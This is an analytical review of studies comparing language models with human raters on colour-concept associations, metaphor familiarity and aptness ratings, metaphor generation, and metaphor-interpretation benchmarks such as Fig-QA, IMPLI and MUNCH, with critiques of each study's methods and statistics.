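The size study claimed that image training is crucial, but its evidence was mixed, as is the evidence on the senses. In Xu and colleagues' table, GPT-4 does far better than GPT-3.5. Its gains were largest on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

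GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. One of the biggest gains also looks suspicious. The 2023 version reports a rise from 0.26 to 0.91 on imageability, which is how easily people can picture a thing. But GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 on concreteness, a closely related scale, so it may simply have had trouble with the imageability question.

Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no special advantage for color. Its correlations with people beat the average of the other models by 0.15 for colors and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which a model can hardly learn from pictures. Richer training on text would explain all three gains. GPT-4's correlation for colors was also lower when it was shown images (0.77) than when it was given hex codes (0.84), although the image figure comes from a single rating per pair and the other from an average of ten.

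*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between two versions of Qwen-3 of the same size, one of which also takes images. Both versions rated how strongly each of 71 colors goes with each of 70 concepts. The average correlation with people's ratings was about 0.38 for the text version and 0.50 for the image version. However, the image version also received a patch of the color, so the gain could come from seeing the color during the test as well as from training.

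Training on images doesn't guarantee humanlike colour associations either. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested image-trained models on a board game in which players match words to squares on a large colour chart. The models matched things like bananas and pumpkins to broad colour categories, but some chose the same blue square for *apple*, *toad* and *axolotl*, while people agreed almost perfectly that apples are red.

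### Newer models and the color of abstract words

Mukherjee and colleagues also come closest to repeating the colour-association task with a stronger model. GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of American students at 0.71 on average when it received only hex codes. A version of GPT-4 that takes images reached 0.80 when given both the code and a colour patch. The ratings of two halves of the student group correlated with each other at 0.93. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so even its results with hex codes don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

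GPT-4 did worse on concepts for which people had no strong colour preferences. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether a concept was abstract made no detectable difference. *Love* and *leisure* are both abstract, but only *love* has a distinctive colour pattern. For many of Nadler and colleagues' words, fewer than half of people chose the most popular colour, so these words are probably more like *leisure*. This may explain some of the difference between GPT-3.5's answers and people's, but not all of it, because colour-blind men judged the same words and their answers were close to other people's.

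Mukherjee and colleagues then used the image-reading model's ratings to choose colours for unlabelled bar charts, and asked 93 students to match each bar to a concept. The students were right 81% of the time, compared with 66% for an earlier group who saw colours chosen from people's own ratings. The earlier group took part online during the pandemic and may have paid less attention, so the model's colours weren't necessarily better, but people could clearly use them.

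Models look weaker at first on the reverse task, choosing a word for a color. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) compares six OpenAI models with 12,369 people surveyed in Japan. For each of 17 colors, participants picked one of ten words in each of eight categories, such as tastes and emotions. Each model's score was how often it picked the most popular word. Newer models did better, and GPT-4o, when shown the colors, had a median score of about 50%, against a chance level of 10%. It did relatively well on landscapes and rhythms and poorly on emotions.

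A participant picked at random would match the most popular human answer less often than GPT-4o did, though Fukushima and colleagues treat a score of 50% as a sign of how much the models still need to improve. People's answers varied so much that, on a typical question, the most popular word can't have had more than about 45% of the votes. The median entropy of the human answers, a measure of spread, was 1.9, and ten equally popular words would give 2.3.

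The study also found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, as one would expect at a temperature of 0.

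## Asking a model to rate metaphors as people do

Before psychologists run an experiment on metaphors, they usually ask a separate group of people to rate the metaphors. People respond faster to metaphors they have met before, so a researcher who compares two kinds of metaphor has to check that one kind isn't more familiar. Ratings give every item a number, which the color choices for *math* and *gricker* did not. But they are slow to collect, and published norms for metaphors have needed between 60 and 600 raters.

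Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, tested whether a model could supply these numbers. They took 687 metaphors that people had already rated, 218 in English from three studies and 469 in Italian from the *Figurative Archive*, an open collection. The ratings covered three scales:

- Familiarity, or how often the rater has come across the expression (639 metaphors).
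- Imageability, or how easily it calls up a mental picture (178 metaphors).
- Comprehensibility, or how natural or suitable it seems (48 metaphors).

In June 2025 the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o the instructions from the original studies. Mangiaterra's doctoral thesis, *Computational Tools as Participants and Models in Metaphor Research* (2026), prints one pair of instructions side by side. Both versions use "A Sheep is a Hill" as an example of nonsense and "Love is a Journey" as an example of figurative language. The models' version leaves out the lines about pressing the space bar and adds a request to answer with only a number. People and models therefore got the same hints, whereas in the size study only the models were told to consider size.

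### From probabilities to a rating

One student's rating is a whole number, but the average of 50 students rarely is. A model that answers once at temperature 0 also gives a whole number, and on a seven-point scale hundreds of metaphors would tie. Mangiaterra and colleagues therefore recorded the three likeliest answers with their token probabilities and took the weighted average. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-turbo gave a probability of 0.768 to the answer 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1, so the rating is

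$$2 \times 0.768 + 3 \times 0.195 + 1 \times 0.037 = 2.158.$$

(The paper calls these weights log probabilities, but the logarithm of a probability can't be positive. They are ordinary probabilities, and here they add up to 1. When the top three add up to less, the researcher has to divide by their total, or the rating comes out too low.)

The weighted average breaks ties, but it doesn't show how the probabilities were spread. A model that gave 0.614 to the answer 1 and 0.386 to the answer 4 would also score 2.158. A group of people who split that way would disagree sharply about the metaphor, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured 2.

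### Agreement by scale and language

The researchers compared the ratings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and people put the metaphors in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They tried GPT-4o-mini through both the ordinary ChatGPT window and the programming interface (API), which lets a researcher set the temperature and read the probabilities.

| Scale and language | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini, API | GPT-4o-mini, chat window | GPT-3.5-turbo |
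|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Imageability, English | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Imageability, Italian | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Familiarity, English | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that the ratings of GPT-4o, the largest model, agreed best with people's in both languages. That is clearly true of Italian, but in English GPT-4o led only on comprehensibility. It was slightly behind GPT-3.5-turbo on familiarity and last on imageability. The English imageability figures come from only 50 metaphors, though, so GPT-4o's true correlation, measured at 0.37, could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

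The models did much better on the literal and nonsensical statements that the original studies had included for comparison. When they rated the two kinds together for comprehensibility, every correlation with people's ratings was 0.96 or higher. However, a rater can achieve most of that agreement just by telling "A Circle is a Shape" from "A Sheep is a Hill". On the familiarity of literal English statements alone, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.63, about the same as for metaphors.

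The models could have seen some of the human ratings in training, but four of the eight sets, with 364 of the 687 metaphors, were not online before October 2023, when the researchers say the models' training data ends. They cite this in support of their results. The thesis reports each set separately, which allows a stronger check. GPT-4o's correlations with the human ratings for familiarity were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.70 on three of the four sets that were not online, and between 0.56 and 0.63 on the four that were. If GPT-4o had been recalling published ratings, its correlations would have been higher on the sets that were online, so recall probably doesn't explain its agreement with people.

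### Physical, bodily and well-worn metaphors

For 308 of the metaphors, the researchers could also compare the familiarity correlations across types that draw on the body and senses to different degrees.

| Kind of metaphor | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | "Parents are shields" | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Physical | "Some singers are nightingales" | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
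| About objects | "That house is a jewel" | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| About body parts | "Those biceps are stones" | −0.16 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Using motion words | "His thoughts were a pendulum" | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Using sound words | "Her chores were a sad tune" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the models agreed less with people on the physical, bodily or sound-based metaphors. These results are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the three models rated the same items, and some items may be hard for all of them. The groups are also small, with 32 to 62 metaphors each, and even GPT-4o's largest gap, 0.77 against 0.60, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

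Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that the models do worse here because they lack perceptual experience, which is one side of the grounding debate. But the scale measures familiarity, or how often someone has come across an expression, and rating that doesn't require a body. A pendulum also isn't obviously less physical than a tune. The researchers attribute the difference between those two groups to English having more words for what people see than for what they hear. If they are right, the models have too little text about sounds, and the result is weak evidence about the role of bodily experience.

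The gap between the models' ratings and people's also widened as the human rating rose. For every extra point that people gave a metaphor, the gap grew by 0.37 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini. The increase was steepest for imageability, followed by familiarity, and slight for comprehensibility. People rated well-worn metaphors highly, much as they would a literal phrase, but the models rated them lower.

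Mangiaterra and colleagues read this as a sign that models draw a firmer line between literal and figurative language. That may be right, but a rater who prefers the low end of the scale would show the same pattern. Someone who answered 2 to everything would be almost right about obscure metaphors and five points too low on those that people rated 7. A rank correlation can't detect this kind of error because it compares only the order of the ratings. A psychologist could therefore use GPT-4o to sort new metaphors from less to more familiar, but shouldn't add its ratings to a list of human ones as if they were equivalent.

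### Putting model ratings in place of human ones

Researchers want familiarity ratings mainly because familiarity affects how people process a metaphor. This suggests that a substitution test is a more practical check of a model's ratings than their correlation with human ratings. The researcher takes a finished experiment in which human ratings predicted people's responses, reruns the analysis with the model's ratings instead, and checks whether the effect remains.

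In the first of the three experiments, people had to decide under time pressure whether each of 64 Italian metaphors made sense. They answered faster when the metaphor was more familiar. The slope of this effect was −0.046 with human ratings, −0.038 with GPT-4o's and −0.044 with those of GPT-4o-mini through the API. Mangiaterra and colleagues also compared how well the analyses fit using the Akaike information criterion, on which a lower score is better. The analysis scored 1,329 with human ratings, 1,331 with GPT-4o's and 1,347 with GPT-4o-mini's, so the fit was about as good with GPT-4o's ratings as with people's, but substantially worse with GPT-4o-mini's. Ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo and from the chat window did not predict response times, as one would expect, since neither set was related to people's ratings of these metaphors.

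The other two experiments recorded electrical activity at the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips. This dip, called the N400, is deeper when the word is harder to fit with what came before. In one experiment, which used 128 metaphors, familiar metaphors produced a shallower dip. Over the middle and back of the head, the effect had a *t* value of 3.72 with human ratings, 3.03 with GPT-4o's, 2.84 with GPT-3.5-turbo's and 2.06 with GPT-4o-mini's. (A *t* value compares an effect with its margin of error, and about 2 is the usual threshold.) Over the front of the head, only the human ratings showed the effect. In the other experiment, familiarity had no effect whichever ratings the researchers used. They count this as agreement between the human and model ratings, but random ratings would also have shown no effect.

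People's ratings of imageability, or how easily they could picture a metaphor, predicted the N400, with *t* values of 2.06 at the front of the head and 2.66 further back. No model's imageability ratings did. On the same 128 metaphors, GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well on imageability (0.65) and familiarity (0.64), so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the models know less about pictures than about familiarity.

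The difference may come from the strength of the human effects. A substitute that correlates with the human ratings at 0.65, and contains no other useful information, keeps roughly 65% of their *t* value. That gives 2.66 × 0.65 = 1.7 for imageability, which is below the threshold, and 3.72 × 0.64 = 2.4 for familiarity, which is above it. Any imperfect copy would probably have lost the weaker effect and kept the stronger one. Human imageability ratings also stopped predicting the N400 once the researchers added the other ratings from the original analysis.

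The model's familiarity ratings could have passed the test by tracking how common an expression's words are, because people also respond faster to common words and phrases. Running a simple frequency count through the same analysis would show whether the model's ratings add anything beyond word frequency.

### Why a stable rating can still be wrong

Mangiaterra and colleagues collected every rating twice, in independent sessions, and expected poor test-retest reliability. The two sets of ratings correlated above 0.90 for every model in every study when collected through the API. Correlations for ratings collected through the chat window ranged from 0.66 for English imageability to 0.91 for comprehensibility.

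The high figures are less impressive than they would be for people, because at temperature 0 the model does almost the same calculation each time it gets the same prompt. Weighting the average by probability also keeps ratings stable, since a small change in the probabilities barely moves a rating of 2.158. In the chat window, researchers can't set the temperature or see the probabilities, so every rating is a whole number that can change by a full point between sessions.

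On one set of Italian metaphors from 2013, GPT-3.5-turbo's two sessions correlated at 0.98. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.02. The model put the metaphors in nearly the same order both times, and that order had nothing to do with people's. The usual formula for how reliability limits validity makes the relationship clear. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of two sets of ratings, the correlation between them should not exceed

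$$r_{xy} \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}.$$

A reliability of 0.98 therefore allows a very high correlation with people but does not produce one. For English imageability, GPT-4o-mini in the chat window had the lowest reliability in the study, 0.66, but the highest correlation with people, 0.56.

### Familiar phrases and fitting ones

All three GPT models came from one company. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, with between 15 and 685 billion parameters. Each model rated 300 two-word English metaphors, such as *broken heart* and *night owl*, that 164 native speakers had already rated. It rated each metaphor three times at its provider's recommended temperature, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

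The table shows how consistent the human ratings were (an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) and the range of the eight models' rank correlations with those ratings. The familiarity and aptness figures are for metaphors shown in a sentence.

| Scale | What it asks | Consistency of human ratings | Models' correlations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Has the rater met the expression before? | 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
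| Metaphoricity | Is it figurative rather than literal? | 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Concreteness | Can people sense what the vehicle conveys? | 0.87 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Aptness | Does the vehicle bring out important features of the topic? | 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Constituency | Which of the two words carries the metaphor? | 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.81 |

Pissani and colleagues conclude that models do well on scales that depend on which words occur together, such as familiarity, and do poorly when they have to relate the topic to the vehicle. Aptness fits this account, because rating *butter fingers* for aptness requires considering whether butter conveys how slippery the fingers are. People weren't especially consistent about aptness, but by the formula above they were consistent enough to allow correlations of about 0.84, far above what any model reached.

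Rating constituency, or which word of a phrase like *early bird* carries the metaphor, requires separating vehicle from topic. Four of the eight models still correlated with people at 0.78 to 0.81, higher than any model did for familiarity. Two others, Mistral and Apertus, were near zero. Mistral was very consistent across its three runs (0.87), so it reliably failed to match people's ratings. The ability to find the vehicle seems to vary by model.

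The way people rate aptness may also contribute to the low agreement. People's familiarity and aptness ratings correlated at 0.75, and the models' familiarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.70 on average. Multiplying the two gives about 0.53, so a typical model would probably have matched people's aptness ratings better by repeating its familiarity rating than it did by rating aptness. People may call a metaphor apt partly because they have heard it often, in which case a model that judged only the fit between topic and vehicle would agree with them less.

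A model can make some judgments about whole metaphors well. In *Capturing the Affective Side of a Metaphor*, Guolo, Martinelli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how positive or negative the emotions evoked by a metaphor are. Its ratings of German and Italian metaphors closely matched people's. For the Italian metaphors, they matched much better than an average of the separate ratings for topic and vehicle, so GPT-4o was doing more than combining ratings of the parts.

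Pissani and colleagues also ran substitution tests, and the results were worse than those for the GPT models. One test used an experiment with 24 of the metaphors, in which people read a sentence such as "John is an early bird so he can..." and chose the next word from two options. They were slower and less accurate at picking *attend* when the wrong option was *fly*, which fits the literal bird, than when it was *cry*. In the *fly* condition, people responded faster and more accurately when the metaphor was apt, and more slowly when it was concrete. Three models' aptness ratings reproduced the effect on speed, and one model's reproduced the effect on accuracy. No model's concreteness ratings reproduced the effect of concreteness.

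Even the successes are doubtful, because the models' aptness ratings for those 24 metaphors had too little relation to people's to substitute for them. The correlations were 0.01, 0.13 and 0.29 for the three models that reproduced the speed effect, and 0.07 for the model that reproduced the accuracy effect. Testing eight models on three effects also gave 24 opportunities for a match by chance. A substitution test on so few items is worth running only after the ratings have agreed with people's.

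### Metaphors that models make themselves

In *On choosing the vehicles of metaphors without a body*, Mangiaterra, Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues (2025) had models choose the vehicle of a metaphor instead of rating someone else's choice. They repeated an experiment from Al-Azary and Katz's *On choosing the vehicles of metaphors 2.0* (2023). In the original, 49 people were given 36 abstract topics, such as *miracle*, and for each one picked from a list of 48 concrete nouns the one that made the best metaphor. Half of the nouns named things that people can easily handle or use, such as an umbrella or a hammer, and half named things they can't, such as a volcano or a rainbow. People chose the second kind 56.4% of the time.

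The models were four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Boredom is a", and compared the probabilities it assigned to the 48 nouns as the next word. Whether people can handle the thing a noun names made no difference in any of the four, but the three larger models favored nouns with few close neighbors in meaning. Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that even huge amounts of text can't replace the bodily experience behind people's choices.

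The two experiments don't support such a sharp contrast. People's preference was mild, and the researchers tested it differently from the models'. Al-Azary and Katz asked whether it held across their 49 participants. Mangiaterra and colleagues asked whether a preference held across the 48 nouns, which is much harder to show with so few. If a handful of popular vehicles such as *cloud* and *rainbow* produced the human result, it would hold across participants but might not hold across nouns. Running both tests on the human data, as Shen and colleagues did with their word pairs in the print-size experiments, would settle this.

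GPT-2 is also a small, old model that nobody had trained to follow instructions, so unlike the people, it was never asked for an apt metaphor. Later models hold more information about handling things than GPT-2's choices suggest. University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026) describes a study in which language models rated 695 words that children learn early. The models' ratings of how easily the body can interact with a thing correlated fairly strongly with people's, as did their ratings of imageability. These results don't show whether a model would use this information when it picks a vehicle, and the size probes showed that a model can hold information that its choices don't reflect.

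In a freer task, Urbonaitė and Shcherbino (2026), in *Brain metaphors generated by humans and large language models*, asked 61 people and eight chat systems to complete prompts such as "The brain is like...". Both groups often compared the brain to a computer. Of the 66 human metaphors, 16 drew on things like body parts, food, containers and nature, including a muscle, a sponge and a bowl of soup, while none of the models' 40 did. Networks, such as a city or a system of highways, made up 45% of the models' metaphors and 9% of people's.

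The forty answers came from only eight systems, so they were bound to be less varied than answers from 61 people. The models also wrote about five times as much as people and usually spelled out the comparison, for instance by matching parts of the brain to parts of a city. They may have treated the prompt as a request to explain the brain, and comparing it to a city explains it better than comparing it to soup.

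## Choosing the right reading of a metaphor, and the cues that give it away

Tests of metaphor interpretation have an answer key, unlike open-ended tasks in which someone might compare the brain to a bowl of soup. A reader told that a girl "had the flightiness of a rock" should conclude that she is stable. But a model can pick the right reading for reasons that have little to do with the metaphor, and much of the research on these tests tries to find out how often this happens.

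### Two metaphors, two readings

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) introduced Fig-QA, a widely used test of this kind, in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*. They paid online workers in the United States to write pairs of unusual metaphors that start alike but mean opposite things, along with a literal version of each. After removing unusable examples, they had 10,256 sentences. One pair compares a girl's flightiness to a sparrow's and a rock's, and the two readings are "The girl was very fickle" and "The girl was very stable". The model gets one metaphor and has to choose between the readings.

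The pairing prevents a model from scoring above chance by ignoring the metaphor and picking whichever reading is the more likely sentence. Such a model will give the same answer for the sparrow and the rock, so it will get exactly one right and score 50%. A model that just links *flightiness* with *fickle* will do the same.

The older models in the study relied heavily on this shortcut. The probability GPT-3 gave a reading after the metaphor had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the probability it gave the reading alone. The largest GPT-3 model chose the right reading 68.41% of the time, compared with 94.42% for ten volunteers, mostly graduate students, who each answered about 115 of the 1,146 test questions. People also made mistakes on ironic comparisons such as "as bubbly as still water", where the first adjective suggests the opposite of the intended meaning.

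Liu and colleagues also used a stricter score that gives credit only for getting both metaphors in a pair right. People got 89.7% of pairs, while Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, got 17.4%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. But the Curie figure can't be quite right unless the two scores cover different questions. Curie got 65.35% of the single questions right, so even if every mistake fell in a different pair, it would have got both right in 30.7% of pairs. The correlation is better evidence that GPT-3 relied on the readings alone.

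### Does one sentence follow from the other?

In the other common format, the model sees two sentences, one of which contains a metaphor, and must decide whether the second follows from the first, a relation called entailment. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) prints four such items from the IMPLI dataset. A program with no information about metaphors can solve all four by answering yes if more than three quarters of the distinct words in the second sentence also appear in the first.

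| First sentence | Second sentence | Words shared | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he absorbed the costs for the accident | he paid for the costs for the accident | 5 of 6 | yes | yes |
| he absorbed the costs for the accident | he absorbed the sunlight after the accident | 4 of 6 | no | no |
| the sales tax is absorbed into the state income tax | the sales tax is incorporated into the state income tax | 7 of 8 | yes | yes |
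| the sales tax is absorbed into the state income tax | the dirty water is absorbed into the clean water | 4 of 7 | no | no |

The opposite one-word rule also works, since the answer in all four items is no exactly when the second sentence repeats *absorbed*. A model could learn either rule without connecting absorbing costs with paying them. Four items don't show how well the rules would do on the whole dataset, but they do show how a model could score well without understanding the metaphor.

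Neither rule works on another dataset, Figurative-NLI. In one example, the first sentence says that a company released a man after many years of service, and the second says either that the company fired him or that it hired him. Each version of the second sentence shares eight of its nine distinct words with the first, so counting shared words gives the same answer for both and gets only one right. To get both right, the model has to identify which meaning of *released* fits.

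### Rewriting the metaphors literally

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri examined whether metaphors or surface features, such as shared words, determine how well models do on these tests. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on five datasets. Four were made by substituting words or writing sentences to a template, while the fifth, Meta4XNLI, uses more natural sentences from existing collections. They turned Fig-QA into an entailment test by pairing each metaphor once with its right reading and once with the wrong one.

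As a control, they had another model, Command R+, write a literal version of every metaphorical sentence. If the metaphors make the items hard, the literal versions should be easier. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model on average. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, so a low figure means the two look alike.

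| Dataset | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, literal | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.1 | 24.2 | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12.4 | 35.2 | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 23.6 | 37.2 | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27.3 | 36.3 | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.4 | 108.4 | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Accuracy fell on all five datasets when the metaphors were removed. The biggest drops came on IMPLI and Figurative-NLI, where the rewriting also made the sentences look most different. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does, and that any "alleged emergent abilities" to understand metaphor come from surface features, examples in the prompt and linguistic knowledge.

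The evidence that sentence length affects accuracy is poor. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences, at 7 words on average, and the lowest accuracy. Meta4XNLI has the longest, at 16 words, and the model did better on it than on Fig-QA or FLUTE. Meta4XNLI also doesn't fit the pattern for overlap, since its sentence pairs are by far the least alike.

The evidence for overlap is better, but overlap can help a model in two different ways. It can give the answer away, as in the IMPLI items above, or it can make a real comparison easier, because when two sentences differ in one word, a reader knows where to look. The paper's examples suggest the second. In one, the first sentence is "And they felt it rising, rising" and the second has *the carpet* in place of *it*. The model correctly said that the second didn't follow from the first. When the first sentence was rewritten to describe experiencing "the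 sensation of something increasing in height", the model wrongly said that the second did follow. A model that treated shared words as a sign of yes would have made the opposite change, from yes to no.

Some of the drop also comes from faulty rewriting. In one item, a woman was Chanel's muse for seven years, while in the literal version she worked as a model for that time. Being a model doesn't make someone a muse, so Qwen's changed answer was reasonable, but it counted as an error because the answer key stayed the same. Other literal versions still contained metaphors. Across the five datasets, Qwen got between 5% and 12% of the items right in the original form and wrong in the rewritten form. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri sorted examples of these errors by cause but didn't count how many had each cause. They also didn't have people answer the rewritten items, which would have shown how many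 still had the right key.

The smaller models' results on Fig-QA are evidence against the paper's conclusion. All four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did better on the literal version, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 7.3 for Gemma-3-4B. All three larger models did worse. The simplest explanation is that metaphors were an obstacle for the small models but much less of one for the large models, whose scores fell mainly because of the clumsy rewriting.

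The prompt behind these figures asks only for a yes or no, and the researchers capped answers at five tokens. The paper calls this prompt chain-of-thought, although that term usually means having a model reason in writing before it answers. The results therefore don't show how well the models could do if they reasoned in writing first.

### Meaning, words and word order

*Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for shortcuts in seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama-3.1-8B, using Fig-QA and the Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH). MUNCH has over 10,000 paraphrases of metaphorical sentences from news, fiction, academic writing and conversation, according to *Dissecting Incongruity* (Tong, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the dataset's first author. Another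 1,500 items include bad paraphrases, chosen to catch models that rely on word similarity instead of interpreting the sentence.

Each model wrote readings of Fig-QA metaphors. Ye and colleagues turned each reading into a list of numbers, as the size study did with words, and measured its distance from a plane through three reference sentences. Two of these were the human readings of the paired metaphors, and the third was a literal sentence written by a model. GPT-4o's readings were closest to the plane on average (0.177), and Llama's were furthest (0.287). One reading far from the plane interpreted monks with "the honor of a lawyer" as having the privilege of legal representation.

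This distance detects off-topic readings. A master's student rated 50 readings from 0 to 2, and those closest to the plane averaged 1.96, compared with 0.84 for those furthest away. But the two human readings are opposites, such as "The monks were very honorable" and "The monks were not honorable", and both lie on the plane. A model that interpreted every metaphor as the opposite of what it means could therefore have a distance of zero, even though Fig-QA was designed to catch that mistake.

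Ye and colleagues also gave the models four readings to choose from. For a blanket "as insulating as a wet tissue", one reading says that the blanket doesn't keep the speaker warm, and the other three say in different words that it does. All seven models scored between 46.0% and 51.7%. Ye and colleagues call this near chance, but picking at random among four options would give 25%. A model would score 50% if it tossed a coin to decide whether the blanket is warm and then picked an option to match.

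It is hard to believe that GPT-4 did that. The item doesn't require reading the metaphor, because the right answer is the only option that disagrees with the other three. In another study, described below, GPT-4 scored over 90% on Fig-QA with two options. When models as different as DeepSeek-R1 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama get almost the same score, a problem with the test seems more likely than a weakness they all share.

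**Word replacement.** A model that reads a metaphor in context should offer different substitutes for a word depending on the sentence. Ye and colleagues asked models for twenty substitutes for each metaphorical word in MUNCH, once with the sentence and once with the word alone, and scored how much the two lists overlapped. Average overlap ranged from 73 to 82 out of 100, and from 65 to 79 when the models had to replace literal words with metaphorical ones.

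Those numbers look high because the scoring is generous. A single word in both lists is enough for the full 100, even if the other nineteen all changed. For "The council appealed by case stated", the dataset's own substitute is *petitioned*, which a good thesaurus would list under *appealed* without reference to the sentence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that overlap doesn't prove that a model ignores context. Scores from people on the same task would have helped to interpret the models' scores, but the study had none.

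The last test asked models whether MUNCH sentences contain a metaphor, before and after the researchers disrupted the grammar. In one version, they replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, giving "The council complainant by case stated". All seven models detected metaphors more often after this change. DeepSeek-R1 went from 28.7% to 46.4% and GPT-4 from 34.7% to 43.7%, though Llama gained only half a percentage point. Ye and colleagues infer that models partly treat a word that doesn't fit as a sign of metaphor.

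That is plausible, but the design weakens the case for it in two ways. Every MUNCH sentence contains a metaphor, and the materials include no literal sentences, so "accuracy" here seems to measure only how often a model says yes. The altered set is also smaller, with about 1,300 sentences against 2,900, and the sentences that allowed a replacement may have been easier to begin with. Oddness alone can't be the cue, because when the researchers scrambled the whole sentence, six of the seven models detected metaphors less often, and Qwen-Turbo's rate fell from 30.4% to 1.2%.

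The low rates on the untouched sentences may reflect a disagreement over what counts as a metaphor. MUNCH takes its sentences from a corpus in which, by Tong's count, metaphors can occur as often as once every eight words. Linguists who label text that closely will mark *appealed* in a legal sentence as a metaphor, though most readers, and evidently most models, wouldn't.

### Metaphors from Serbian poems

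*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that a model can interpret metaphors that are new to it. The researchers first tested GPT-4 on Fig-QA, where it scored 91.27% without any examples. They counted its answer as wrong on the 3.35% of questions where it replied that neither reading fitted. Without those questions, its accuracy would be 94.4%, the same as the volunteers'. Preferring the more likely sentence can't explain this score, because a model that ignores the metaphors gets about half of the questions right. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because the dataset came out nine months after GPT-4's training data ended.

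Crowdworkers' metaphors are easy, though, so the researchers turned to poetry. A literary expert collected metaphors from more than 65 Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The researchers put 55 of them into the form "X is Y" and had them translated into English, which gave sentences such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". They then checked whether GPT-4 could have known the metaphors already:

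- They gave it the list of poems in Serbian. It said that it could analyze 14 of them, but it couldn't supply the missing lines of any.
- They searched the web for each English sentence and found 19 of the 55 in pages from before 2022.

GPT-4 and 39 psychology students in Los Angeles wrote short interpretations of metaphors. The prompt asked for an interpretation of an "expression" and never mentioned metaphor. Three other students, who didn't know a model was involved, rated each answer. An answer got 2 points if it applied fitting properties of the vehicle to the topic, 1 if the properties were less fitting, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison.

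GPT-4 had a higher average than any of the 39 students. Its advantage was no larger on the 19 metaphors that were already online. With only one model to compare with the students, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Asking for a written interpretation removes the cues that come from listed options, but the wording of the metaphor can still serve as a cue. GPT-4 explained "Love is radiance" by calling love "the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives". Much of that answer rephrases *radiance*, and it would plausibly earn full marks for applying the vehicle's properties to the topic. The students took part for course credit and lost points for blank or careless answers. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 wrote better short interpretations than students with little reason to try hard, but not that it understands poetry better than they do.

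The reversed metaphors give better evidence. Each student saw about half of the metaphors in reverse, as in "A butterfly is a man". People often repaired these by interpreting them in their original order, for instance by writing that a man goes through many phases of growth. They did so in 50% of cases, and GPT-4 in 56%. A program that lists what the two words have in common might also produce the repaired reading, since it would ignore the order. But GPT-4 mostly repaired the same metaphors as people did (a correlation of 0.79 across the 55) and kept the reversed order for the others. Matching people item by item would require some sense of which comparisons work only in one direction.

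Finally, GPT-4 interpreted eight short English poems, six unpublished and two published too recently to be in its training data. The poet Koon Woon graded the interpretations without knowing their source, giving seven the top grade and one the second-highest. Woon had written three of the poems and could judge whether GPT-4 had found their intended meaning. After grading the last interpretation, Woon guessed that the critic might be an AI program, because it got the themes right but said little about how a reader feels.

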